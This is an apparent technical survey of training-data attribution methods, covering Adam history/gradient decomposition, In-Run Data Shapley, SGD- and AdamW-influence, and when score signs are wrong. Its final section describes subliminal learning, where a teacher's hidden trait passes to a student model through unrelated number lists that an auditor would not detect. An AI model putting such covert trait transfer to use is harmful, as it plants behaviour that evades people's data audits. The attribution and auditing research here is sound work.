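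### Splitting an update into history and current gradient

The path integral is an average slope times a movement, so it can divide credit among any movements that add up to the update. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) divides credit exactly by training sample as well as by parameter or layer.

F can be a function other than the loss that training reduces. In *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Wiewel and Yang (2019) trained a small image network on a new task and integrated the gradient of the loss on an old task along the training path, to find which parameters caused the forgetting. When the new task consisted of new classes, the last layers contributed most to the forgetting.

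Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, also study forgetting, but they divide each update by where it came from in the optimizer. Adam adds the newest gradient to a running average of earlier ones, so an update is

δ = h + c + r

where h is the part from the stored average (history), c is the part from the current gradient, and r is a tiny remainder from reconstructing the update. The path integral gives each part a share of the change in F.

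Ruscio and colleagues trained three language models, Pythia-410M, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, to classify the sentiment of texts and then, for 128 updates, to classify news topics. In all 18 runs, the total probability the models put on the old answers fell, a drop they call leakage. In 16 of those runs, the models nevertheless became better at choosing between the old answers.

In each of 13 runs, history increased leakage and the current gradient reduced it, according to first-order scores summed over all 128 updates. Breaking history down by age showed that the increase came from gradients at least five steps old. In one Qwen run, history contributed +11.2 nats (units of natural-log probability) and the current gradient −2.7, while the measured rise was 10.5.

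In all 13 runs, leakage rose by more than the two sums predicted, and in two Pythia runs the prediction had the wrong sign. In one, leakage was predicted to fall by 0.464 nats but rose by 0.136. In the other, it was predicted to fall by 0.049 but rose by 0.084. The total error in the first run was about 0.6 nats, which averages less than 0.005 per update. Errors this small can reverse the sign of the total if they consistently have the same sign.

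The first-order score was more reliable for single steps. Ruscio and colleagues integrated the old-task loss along a random sample of Pythia and SmolLM2 updates, and 87 of the 96 test measurements passed their numerical checks. The loss rose by more than 0.05 nats in 19 of these. The first-order score accounted for most of the rise in 17 cases, curvature added a substantial part in the other two, and no score had the wrong sign. In a companion experiment, eight models learned made-up associations over 3,072 updates. Of these updates, 421 raised the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats, and the first-order score predicted a fall for only four of them. Errors were more common when smaller rises were included, with 17 in 200 cases for OLMo-1B.

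The largest rise in loss among those four came at update 21 of an OLMo run. The first-order scores were −0.089 for history and −0.041 for the current gradient, but the loss rose by 0.288. Integration gave +0.310 for history and −0.022 for the current gradient, so history accounted for the entire rise even though its first-order score indicated a decrease. The slope changed so sharply along this step that the calculation used 157 points. At another OLMo update, even 1,025 points weren't enough to pass the convergence checks, although the sum matched the measured change to within a millionth of a nat. Lan and colleagues' tolerances apply only to the sum, so they wouldn't have detected this convergence failure.

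Ruscio and colleagues also divided the curvature term itself. If K is the curvature along the step, weighted by 1 − s, then leaving out r, everything after the first-order score equals

hᵀKh + cᵀKc + 2hᵀKc

The last term is the interaction between history and the current gradient. One pair of Pythia runs differed in whether the new task used the same answer words as the old one. At update 9 of this pair, the interaction term had the opposite sign from the total.

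| New task's answers | First-order score | History alone | Current gradient alone | Interaction | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | +0.049 | +0.056 | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.100 |
| Same words | +0.098 | +0.082 | +0.013 | −0.054 | +0.139 |

Curvature raised the loss in both runs, by 0.050 and 0.041, even though the interaction between the current gradient and history lowered it. The straight-line integral splits this interaction equally between the two. In the run with the same answer words, this changes the current gradient's curvature contribution from +0.013 to −0.014. Assigning the whole interaction to history would have left that contribution at +0.013, and the contributions would sum to the same total under either rule.

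History's share also differs from the effect of removing it. To measure that effect, Ruscio and colleagues erased the stored average at chosen points and rescaled the next update to its original length. At update 8 of one SmolLM2 run, the old-task loss rose by 0.080 with history and fell by 0.036 without it. At the same update in another run, it fell by 0.038 with history and by only 0.012 without it. After 32 more updates, the runs with erased history had a lower average old-task loss in all six Adam settings. Some of this benefit may come from learning the new task more slowly. When the researchers compared Pythia runs at equal loss on the new task, erasing history raised the old-task loss by 0.004 at one level and lowered it by 0.026 at another.

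## In-Run Data Shapley: dividing each step among its training examples

Auditors usually want to credit training examples rather than parameters. Since each example is either in a batch or not, they can use the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. Let U(S) be what a group S would earn on its own, with U = 0 for the empty group. The marginal contribution of player z to a group S without z is U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S). The Shapley value of z is found by averaging this contribution over all groups of the same size, then averaging those results over all sizes from 0 to N − 1, where N is the number of players. Averaging z's marginal contribution over every order in which the players could join gives the same number.

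The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Null player: a player who makes no difference to any group gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every group get the same value.
- Linearity: if one game's payoff is a weighted sum of the payoffs of two others, each player's value is the same weighted sum.
- Efficiency: the values of all the players sum to the payoff of the whole group. This is completeness.

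The axioms allow either the straight-line integral or the average over orders when quantities are continuous, but they leave no such choice when a player can only be in or out.

### From retraining to a game inside each batch

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the rule to training data in 2019. In their Data Shapley, the players are the training examples and U(S) is the performance of a model trained only on S, so each marginal contribution is the difference in performance between two trained models. Even 20 examples have more than a million subsets. Random sampling reduces the number of subsets, but each one sampled still needs its own training run.

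Wang and colleagues object to retraining for reasons besides the compute it requires. Retrained models vary with initialization and data order, so the values are noisy. The values also reflect what a training procedure does on average, while an auditor usually cares about the one run that produced the deployed model. It also isn't clear whether a small subset should be trained with the same learning rate and batch size as the full data set.

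Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, treats every training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch B, and the payoff is the change in F if only the examples in S had contributed to the update:

U_t(S) = F(θ_t − η Σ_{z∈S} ∇ℓ(z; θ_t)) − F(θ_t)

F is the loss on a validation text, so a negative payoff is an improvement. η includes division by the batch size. Examples outside the batch get a value of zero for that step. By linearity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values at the steps that used it.

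In-Run Data Shapley requires no retraining, but computing exact values for a batch of 16 would still mean measuring F for all 65,536 subsets at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate F by the first one or two terms of its Taylor expansion, which makes the average over subsets easy to compute.

### The first-order value

If F is a straight line over the step, the payoff becomes a sum with one term per example:

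U_t(S) ≈ −η Σ_{z∈S} ∇F(θ_t) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_t)

Adding z changes this sum by the same amount whatever else is in S, so the Shapley value of z is its own term in the sum, which is the ordinary first-order score. Summing this score over the steps that used z gives the idealized version of TracIn, apart from the sign convention. The Shapley argument justifies dividing the step this way, provided that F is close to linear, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

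Wang and colleagues made it practical to compute the score at every step, whereas TracIn's developers, Garima Pruthi and colleagues, had settled for a few checkpoints. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and the error signal b that backpropagation delivers to its output. The dot product of two such gradients is (a · a′)(b · b′). For text, it is a sum of these terms over pairs of token positions. One backward pass over the batch and the validation text together provides every a and b, so the scores add little to the running time. But someone has to choose the validation text before training starts.

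### The curvature correction

The second-order version keeps the curvature term, so the approximate F is a quadratic. For any quadratic, as the hand calculation showed, an example's Shapley value is its first-order score plus half of its curvature interaction with the whole step. Each example moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z; θ_t), which gives

φ_z = −η ∇F · ∇ℓ(z) + (η²/2) ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H Σ_{j∈B} ∇ℓ(j)

with all gradients taken at θ_t and H the Hessian of F. For the two examples that overshoot together, the correction adds ½ × (−1.5) × (−3) = 2.25 to each first-order value of −1.5, which gives the right answer of +0.75.

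Wang and colleagues point out that the correction makes near copies share their value. If a batch contains ten identical examples, each one's correction is ten times as large as it would be alone, and with positive curvature this reduces the benefit credited to each. But the formula includes only the current batch, so an earlier copy keeps its full value, while a copy in a later batch may get a lower value because the model has already learned the text. Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs used 16 sequences per batch, so two copies of a web page would rarely be in the same batch.

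### What the values add up to

Exact Shapley values for the true game are complete if training uses plain stochastic gradient descent. By efficiency, the values in a batch sum to U_t(B), which is the measured change F(θ_{t+1}) − F(θ_t), and these sums add up to the change over the run. Estimates from random orders are also complete, because the intermediate values of F cancel when the marginal contributions in any one order are added. A single random order therefore gives the exact total even if its values for individual examples are poor.

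First- and second-order values sum to the corresponding approximation of the step's effect, which can differ from the actual effect. Wang and colleagues describe them as exact Shapley values for an approximate payoff. The values satisfy all four axioms for that payoff, but this doesn't show how close it is to the real one. In the earlier example with F = θ³ − 9.5θ, the exact Shapley values were +0.5 and −2, and F fell by 1.5. The first-order values are −9.5 and −19, for a total of −28.5. The second-order values are identical because the curvature at the starting point is zero, so the first value still has the wrong sign.

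Even exact in-run values don't measure the effect of training on a subset. Wang and colleagues interpret the overall payoff of a subset S as the loss change of a run that uses only S, but each step's payoff is computed from θ_t, the parameters produced by training on the full data set. A run on a smaller subset would have different parameters after the first missing example.

Suppose two consecutive steps train on identical examples, F and the training loss are both ½θ², and η = 0.5. Then θ goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

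| Quantity | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-run value | −0.375 | −0.094 | −0.469 |
| Change in F when training on this example only | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.750 |
| Data Shapley with retraining | −0.234 | −0.234 | −0.469 |

Both Shapley methods are complete here, but they divide the total differently. The second example's in-run value is a quarter of the effect it would have alone, only because it came second. The symmetry axiom doesn't prevent this, since the two examples are not interchangeable in the in-run game. Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline in GPT-2, where average values moved toward zero as training went on.

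Holding the path fixed was a deliberate choice. The result of a particular run depends on the order of its data, and the Shapley axioms apply to functions of sets, not of sequences. Extending them to sequences is not straightforward, according to Wang and colleagues. What the choice leaves out is visible in a formula for the effect of removal, which the same four researchers and James Zou used in a separate paper. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the final loss without z at step s, minus the final loss with it, as

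η_s ∇F(θ_T)ᵀ [∏_{k=s+1}^{T−1} (I − η_k H_k)] ∇ℓ(z; θ_s)

H_k is the curvature of the training loss at step k, and I is the identity matrix. Each factor in the product over later steps is the many-parameter version of the 1 − ηh that reversed a correct score in the one-parameter example. The first-order in-run value omits this product and uses the gradient of F at step s instead of at the end of the run.

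### Small average errors and signs near zero

In the 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues tested the approximations on GPT-2. They drew 20 random subsets of a batch and compared the predicted change in validation loss with the measured change after applying each subset's part of the update.

| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | under 5% | under 2% |
| 0.0001 | under 10% | under 4% |

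The errors are larger at the smaller learning rate, although by Taylor's theorem they should be smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of measuring very small changes in loss. That is plausible but probably not the whole explanation, because measurement noise should affect both approximations equally, and the curvature correction seems to have cut the error by more than half.

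When the relative error is below 100%, the predicted total for the subset has the right sign. The reported percentages are much weaker evidence that the sign is right for single examples. They are averages, and Wang and colleagues excluded 20% of the cases as outliers because the relative error becomes very large when the true change is close to zero. The sign is most likely to be wrong in those cases. The subsets were also mostly large. In a batch of 16, only 16 of the 65,535 nonempty subsets consist of one example.

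A small error in the total can hide a wrong sign. Suppose 15 examples each change the loss by −1 and their first-order scores are all correct. A sixteenth example has a score of −0.1 but a true value of +0.3. The predicted total is −15.1 and the true total is −14.7, an error of less than 3%.

The published version, from 2025, reports a rank correlation above 0.94 instead of the percentages. It also compares the values of single examples with estimates from 1,000 random orders, for one GPT-2 step with a batch of 16. The root-mean-square error of the first-order values was about 0.0003. An error of that size is harmless for a value of 0.01 but could easily reverse the sign of a value of 0.0001. In another experiment in the paper, most texts had values close to zero.

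For a single example, a better check is to compare the two terms of the second-order formula. If the curvature term is about as large as the first-order term and has the opposite sign, the sign of the example's Shapley value is uncertain. If the curvature term is much smaller, the sign is probably right for that step, although higher-order terms could still reverse it.

### Removing the text with negative values

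In one experiment where signs mattered directly, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on text from the Pile, a public pretraining data set that its makers had already filtered. They scored each sequence of up to 1,024 tokens against the Pile's validation set. Their reported values count a reduction in loss as positive, so a negative value means that the sequence raised the validation loss. Training used 16 sequences per step, or 320,000 in total, and about 16% of them (roughly 51,000) had negative second-order values.

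They removed these sequences and trained a new model on the rest for 10,000 steps with the same settings. It reached a validation loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Some of the removed text was clearly worthless, such as blank space, meaningless numbers or stray symbols. Other sequences looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect these merely differed from the validation set.

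The result is good evidence that the removed sequences were worse than average as a group, but it can't confirm that each one was harmful. If a few thousand junk sequences caused most of the harm, removing them would speed up training even if many of the other negative signs were wrong. First-order values led to about the same speedup as second-order ones, so the curvature correction made no visible difference to the filtering. Removing text selected by influence functions, an older method that uses only the final model to estimate the effect of removing training data, also sped up training, though by slightly less.

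### The extension to Adam

Another problem with the GPT-2 values is that the formulas describe plain stochastic gradient descent, but the model was trained with AdamW (Adam with a separate shrinking of the weights). Even exact values would therefore sum to the change that a plain step from each θ_t would have caused. Wang and colleagues knew this and argued that the simpler formula works well enough as a proxy.

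*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that. Apart from small corrections, Adam moves the parameters by −η m_t/√v_t, where m_t and v_t are running averages of the gradients and squared gradients. Because of the division, one example's gradient changes how far the other examples' gradients move the parameters, so the examples' contributions no longer add. Both averages also include gradients from earlier batches, whose examples are not players in the current game.

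Adam's steps can also be much longer than those of plain gradient descent, so Taylor errors measured on plain steps may understate the errors on Adam's. At a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of length 1 moves the parameters by 0.001 under plain gradient descent. Ding and colleagues found that after the first steps of training, Adam moves the median parameter by around 1% of the learning rate. If every one of GPT-2's 124 million parameters moved that far, the step's length would be about 0.11.

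To measure how much the optimizer matters, Ding and colleagues estimated Data Shapley values by retraining on subsets with SGD and with Adam. The two sets had a correlation of only 0.058. Noise from retraining must account for part of this low correlation, and comparing two sets of SGD values would show how much. They also report a correlation of 0.11 between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam. But when they scored examples within a single Adam run, the SGD formula reached a correlation of 0.84. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing different runs.

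Their new score fixes the optimizer state at its recorded values, m_{t−1} and v_{t−1}, and asks what update Adam would make from there with only the gradient of z. For speed, they also take the divisor from the previous step, called A here, which gives

φ_z ≈ −η ∇F · (c₁ m_{t−1}/A) − η ∇F · (c₂ ∇ℓ(z)/A)

With Adam's usual settings, c₁ is close to 0.9 and c₂ is close to 0.1 after the early steps. The second term is again a product of gradients, up to a fixed rescaling, so the fast method for computing such products still works.

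Completeness fails in this form. The first term comes from history and is the same for every example, so summing over the batch counts it once per example, although the real step contains it only once. The second term uses each example's gradient as if it were the whole batch's, while the real step averages the gradients. The sum is therefore too large by a factor equal to the batch size. Suppose a batch has four examples, the history term is −0.9, and the gradient terms are −0.5, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The predicted change for the step is −0.9 plus the average of the gradient terms, or −0.95.

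| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues' score | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | none | −3.8 |
| The same, divided by 4 | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.15 | none | −0.95 |
| History kept separate | −0.125 | −0.025 | +0.025 | +0.075 | −0.9 | −0.95 |

Dividing by the batch size restores the sum to first order, but all four examples still appear to lower the loss, even though two of the gradients pushed it up. An example with a zero gradient would also get credit, which violates the null-player axiom if history moves the parameters whether or not the example is present. In that case, the history term should cancel from every marginal contribution, leaving the values in the last row. Ding and colleagues leave the term in their proof. The equal split is a valid Shapley value only in a game where an empty batch would stop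 the update, which seems an odd way to describe momentum. Crediting history to the earlier examples that produced it requires unrolling, or tracing their effect through the optimizer's later updates.

Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.999 between their full formula and the measured results of one-step Adam updates. The correlation stayed above 0.96 across learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.001. One-step updates are a more limited reference than exact Shapley values, which would average each example's contribution over subsets of the batch. Adding a constant to every score in a step also leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't rule out the problem with the history term. The fast version had a correlation of 0.98 with the full formula, but only 0.75 during the first ten steps, when updates are large and the old divisor is a poor approximation of the new one.

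The new Adam score did much better than the SGD formula at finding the source of a rewritten sentence. Ding and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 variant on Wikipedia text and ranked about 1,000 training texts by their value for each rewritten version. For a light paraphrase, the original ranked 7th on average with the Adam score and 150th with the SGD formula. But in a similar test by Wang and colleagues, who also trained with AdamW, the SGD formula ranked the original first among some 320,000 texts. The SGD formula evidently works in some AdamW runs but not others.

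A pruning experiment on movie-review sentiment supports the Adam score less clearly. Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-scored 10%, 20% or 30% of 5,000 training examples and retrained. With Adam scores and AdamW training, accuracy was 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points higher than after random removal. With SGD scores and SGD training, the gains were larger (2.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points), but overall accuracy was lower. Neither comparison tests the disputed case, in which SGD scores are used to prune data for an AdamW run.

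## AdamW-influence: how optimizer, learning rate and run length distort scores

Even when the behavior function F is linear, a score can have the wrong sign if it assumes an optimizer that the run didn't use. Suppose F has gradient (1, −1) and a training example's loss has gradient (3, 4). Plain gradient descent would move the parameters by −η(3, 4), so the raw gradient product predicts that F changes by −η(3 − 4) = +η. But suppose the real optimizer multiplies the gradient's two coordinates by 1 and 1/4, as Adam would if past gradients had been four times larger in the second coordinate. The parameters then move by −η(3, 1), and F changes by −η(3 − 1) = −2η.

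The sign flips because the two coordinates change F in opposite directions and the rescaling shrinks one change more than the other. If every coordinate changed F in the same direction, no positive rescaling could flip the sign. Opposing changes are probably common in neural networks, since Lan and colleagues found that barely half of the parameters helped reduce the loss at a typical step.

The simplest fix is to rescale the gradients before multiplying them. *OptiSelect* (2026) credits this correction to LESS, a 2024 method for choosing instruction-tuning data. LESS selected better data for Adam-trained models with the correction than without it. But Adam's running averages also carry an example's gradient into later updates. A single-step score, such as the in-run Shapley score that Ding and colleagues adapted to Adam, can't attribute that delayed part to the example.

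### Removing one example from plain gradient descent

To include the delayed part, we can compare the original run with one where example z is removed from a single step and the later batches stay the same. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) calls the difference between the two runs SGD-influence and shows how to estimate it without rerunning anything.

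Let d be the parameters of the run without z minus those of the actual run. Just after z's step, d = η∇ℓ(z), where η includes division by the batch size. At the next step both runs use the same batch, but their gradients differ by about Hd, where H is the curvature of the batch's loss, so d becomes d − ηHd, or (I − ηH)d. Repeating this to the end of the run and multiplying by the gradient of F gives the removal formula already compared with In-Run Data Shapley. The formula has ∇F(θ_T) on the left, ∇ℓ(z; θ_s) on the right, and a factor (I − ηH) between them for each later step. A positive value means F would have ended higher without z.

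Hara and colleagues evaluate the product from the left. They start with u = ∇F(θ_T) and go backward through the run. At each step they score every example in the batch by ηu · ∇ℓ(z), then replace u with u − ηHu. Software can compute Hu without building the full matrix H. One pass scores all the examples for one F, but it requires the saved parameters from every step.

They tested the estimates by retraining without each of 200 examples, one at a time. They left the example out of every epoch, whereas later work usually removes it from a single step. They then compared the estimated and actual rankings of the examples using Kendall's tau, which is the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order. For logistic regression, which has a convex loss, tau was 0.93 to 0.95 on three data sets. For a small neural network, it was 0.75 on one data set and 0.45 on the other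 two, where only about 72% of pairs were in the right order.

In theory, the error could get much worse in long runs. Hara and colleagues' error bound for non-convex losses grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps, but only by assuming that the learning rate and the curvature both shrink during training. The curvature assumption fits badly with the edge of stability, where the largest curvature rises and then stays high.

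Wang and colleagues' main contribution was speed. Their method, data value embedding (DVEmb), replaces H with a sum of products of the batch's own gradients, called a Gauss–Newton approximation. The formula for z's effect then becomes a recursion over later examples:

e(z) = η∇ℓ(z) − η Σ_{z′ used later} [∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)] e(z′)

Here e(z) is the estimated parameter difference at the end of the run. Someone who has stored these vectors can score any F afterward with one dot product, so they don't need to choose the test prompts before training. On Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the method computed 668 embeddings per second, compared with 42 for the fastest influence-function software that Wang and colleagues knew of.

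The approximation introduces errors in the signs and sizes of scores. A sum of such products can't have negative curvature, so DVEmb can't represent the slightly negative curvature that Cai and colleagues found throughout language-model pretraining.

DVEmb also assumes plain SGD. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that SGD worked well as a stand-in for Adam in their experiments. However, their comparison with actual retraining used a small image classifier trained with SGD, so it couldn't reveal errors caused by assuming the wrong optimizer.

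### Following the perturbation through AdamW's memory

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng et al.) derives the corresponding estimate for AdamW, called AdamW-influence. AdamW moves each parameter by −ηm/√v and also shrinks it slightly (weight decay), and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the running averages m and v fade. Under SGD, deleting an example's gradient amounts to a single shift in the parameters, but under AdamW it also changes m and v, so the calculation has to track how all three differ from the original run.

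Let g be the batch gradient at z's step and q the part of it that came from z. Leaving out small corrections that matter mostly early in training, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Removing q changes m by −(1 − β₁)q and v by about −2(1 − β₂)gq, separately for each parameter.
2. These changes alter the update, so the parameters of the two runs now differ by d = η(1 − β₁)q/√v − η(1 − β₂)mgq/v^{3/2}.
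3. At the next step, the difference d changes the batch gradient by Hd. The earlier changes to m and v fade by factors of β₁ and β₂, and Hd adds new ones.
4. The new changes to m and v alter d again, and weight decay shrinks it slightly. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the end of the run, where the dot product of d with ∇F(θ_T) gives the score.

Momentum delays an example's effect. If v stays fixed and the training loss has no curvature, then with β₁ = 0.9 only 10% of the effect arrives at the example's own step, and 65% arrives within ten steps.

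AdamW's running average of squared gradients, v, can reverse the sign of an example's effect. Let F = θ, and suppose that every batch has a gradient of 1 and that v has settled at 1. Without momentum or weight decay, each update lowers θ by η. If an extra example raises one batch's gradient to 3, then with β₂ = 0.95, v rises to 1.4 and that update lowers θ by 2.5η, which is 1.5η more than usual. But v then takes time to decay back to 1, so the following updates are smaller than η. By the 14th of them, the total shortfall exceeds the extra 1.5η, and it eventually reaches 3.3η. The example therefore lowers F at its own step but leaves the final F about 1.8η higher. Neither F nor the training loss has any curvature here, so the reversal is due entirely to v.

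AdamW-influence includes this path, but only to first order. In the example, removing the extra gradient of 2 lowers v by 0.4, while the formula in step 1 gives 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) isolates the missing quadratic term in an exact formula for the error. The formula also includes a term for piecewise-linear networks, where a perturbation can push a unit across the boundary between two linear pieces. The paper also shows that the effect of a change in m or v on the parameters can grow for several steps, even in a stable system where it eventually dies out. The sign and size of an example's effect therefore depend on when we measure it.

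AdamW-influence needs about three times as much working memory and computation as the SGD version because it follows three differences. Deng and colleagues also use the Gauss–Newton approximation. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they can't compress the gradients by random projection, because AdamW scales each parameter separately and a projection mixes the parameters together. They instead follow a random subset of the parameters in all but their smallest network, and for language models they average the scores over ten such subsets.

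### How well the scores match retraining

Deng and colleagues compared both methods with actual training reruns that left one example out of one step. For the language models, they did this for 50 training examples and averaged the rank correlation over 256 test examples. All the models in this table were trained with AdamW.

| Model and training data | Steps | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
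|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 78 | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit classifier | 78 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, 512 texts of 128 tokens | 48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, 512 texts of 128 tokens | 48 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, 512 texts of 256 tokens | 48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.321 | 0.672 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 texts of 256 tokens | 96 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 texts of 256 tokens | 96 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.393 | 0.785 |
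| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 64 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

(The step counts follow from the data and batch sizes. The Llama runs ended before their 100-step warm-up did, so the learning rate never reached the value listed.)

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation for both language models. The reverse test also supports the explanation that each method works when it describes the optimizer the run used. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifier with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

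Another comparison found almost no penalty for a mismatched optimizer. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025), the ordinary correlation between SGD-influence and leave-one-out retraining was 0.665 for models trained with SGD and 0.681 for models trained with Adam. DVEmb scored 0.629 and 0.633. Those models trained for 20 epochs, and the target was the effect of removing an example from all of training instead of from one step, so the results don't directly contradict Deng and colleagues'. They suggest that how much a mismatched optimizer hurts accuracy varies a lot between settings.

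Deng and colleagues report rank correlations throughout their paper and its appendices, but never the fraction of scores with the correct sign. If the scores and the true effects followed a joint normal distribution centered on zero, a rank correlation of 0.842 would mean that roughly 83% of the signs agree, compared with 67% for 0.480 and 59% for 0.276. Guessing would give 50%. But real effects may not be centered on zero, since most training text might lower the loss on most test text. A method could then get nearly every sign right while ranking the examples badly.

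### Learning rate and the steps that remain

Deng and colleagues divide the error of SGD-influence into three parts. The first, optimizer mismatch, is the error that switching to AdamW-influence removes. The second is the error in the estimated parameter difference d, which they attribute to linearization. The third includes other higher-order terms and hardware noise, such as rounding and the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In the digit classifier, linearization accounted for most of the error that remained after they matched the optimizer, and the third part was consistently small.

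Linearization may not be the only cause, because the estimate of d also relies on the Gauss–Newton approximation and, in most settings, a random subset of parameters. In a second digit classifier, a convolutional network, AdamW-influence scored 0.791 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.767 at 10⁻⁶. Linearization error should be smaller at the lower rate, so something else must have limited the score. The random subset is a likely cause, because the simpler classifier, which didn't use one, reached 0.948 at 10⁻⁶. Exact unrolled derivatives would avoid both shortcuts but would still be linear estimates.

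A higher learning rate increases each step's linearization error, and the errors accumulate over more steps when more of the run remains. The GPT-2 results in the table show both effects. Doubling the run from 48 to 96 steps lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. In the digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues compared.

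However, these runs are short. The GPT-2 run that Wang and colleagues scored with In-Run Data Shapley took 20,000 steps, about 200 times as many as the longest run here. Nothing in the table supports trusting AdamW-influence over a whole run of that length, and the drop at 10⁻⁴ is a reason to distrust it.

Optimizer mismatch made up a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of training. Correcting it therefore helps most where the linear estimate is already good. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the correction nearly tripled the digit classifier's correlation, but only to 0.205.

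Deng and colleagues also derived a way to predict which examples have the largest errors without retraining. For parameter i at step t, the error added is roughly proportional to

η_t (‖d‖²/√v_i + [Hd]_i²/v_i)

where ‖d‖ is the length of the parameter difference. The first term comes from changes in the curvature of the loss and arises with any optimizer. The second comes from Adam's squared gradients. They add these errors over the remaining steps, which takes one extra product with H at each step. In the two digit classifiers, the result had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in d, across 4,992 training examples per setting.

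An auditor can use this error proxy to choose which examples to recheck by retraining. The proxy can't establish that a particular score has the right sign, because it gives only the relative size of the error and measures it in the parameters instead of in F. A large error in d doesn't change the score if it is perpendicular to the gradient of F, and a small one can reverse the sign of a score that is close to zero.

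For choosing training data, Deng and colleagues avoid long runs altogether. At each step they score a batch of candidates by their estimated effect on validation loss K steps later and train only on the best ones. A longer look-ahead captures more of an example's delayed effect but accumulates more error. They tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25 on a digit classifier, and the lowest test error came at these values:

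| Learning rate | Best K |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 |

Since 25 was the longest look-ahead they tried, the best value at 10⁻⁴ could be higher. For Llama 3.2-1B they used K = 2. After fine-tuning on half of the candidates, the model's perplexity on test questions (lower is better) was 1.886 when AdamW-influence selected the data, 2.029 when SGD-influence did, and 2.152 when TracIn did after a complete run. These results show how well the methods pick useful data, and the K that gives the best model may not give the most accurate scores.

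### First-order scores and further training

A plain gradient product leaves out later training. It is the SGD-influence formula with every factor (I − ηH) replaced by I, so it should do well over one step and worse as the run continues. *RL-IF* (2026) reports this pattern in reinforcement learning, with fixed training data and horizons of up to five steps. TracIn's scores correlated highly with leave-one-out retraining one step ahead but missed the longer-range effects. The correlation for a method that follows those effects declined only slowly as the horizon grew.

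Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, found a similar decline after training had ended. They considered an auditor who has the final model and the training data but no checkpoints. Because such an auditor can't measure what an example contributed during training, they proposed measuring how sensitive the final model is to it. They trained the final model further with and without the example, averaging the results over 100 random data orders.

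Gradient products at the final model initially matched these measurements about as well as any method did, but the match declined with further training. It declined less for influence functions, which use curvature to estimate where training would eventually settle, but they never matched as well as gradient products did at their best. Wei and colleagues suggest that the decline is faster when the final model is farther from a minimum of its training loss, because further training then moves the parameters more. All the methods did much worse on an image classifier and a BERT language model than on small networks trained on tabular data.

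They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is more sensitive to signs than a rank correlation. It treats the two lists of scores as vectors and measures the angle between them, so adding a constant to every score changes the result. But in their main experiments they subtracted the average effect over all the removed examples from each measured effect. An example therefore gets a positive value if the change in test loss from removing it was above average, even if the loss fell.

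## When later training reverses the effect of earlier data

In the formulas, the effect of removing an example depends on every later training step, so changing the later training can change the sign of the effect even when the example's own update stays the same. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested this on language models by training two copies of a model on slightly different data and then continuing to train both in several ways.

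### Subliminal trait transfer

The data came from subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates unrelated text, such as lists of three-digit numbers. Researchers discard any output that contains more than the numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student sometimes acquires the trait and answers "cat" when asked for its favorite animal. An auditor reading the training data would find no hint of the trait.

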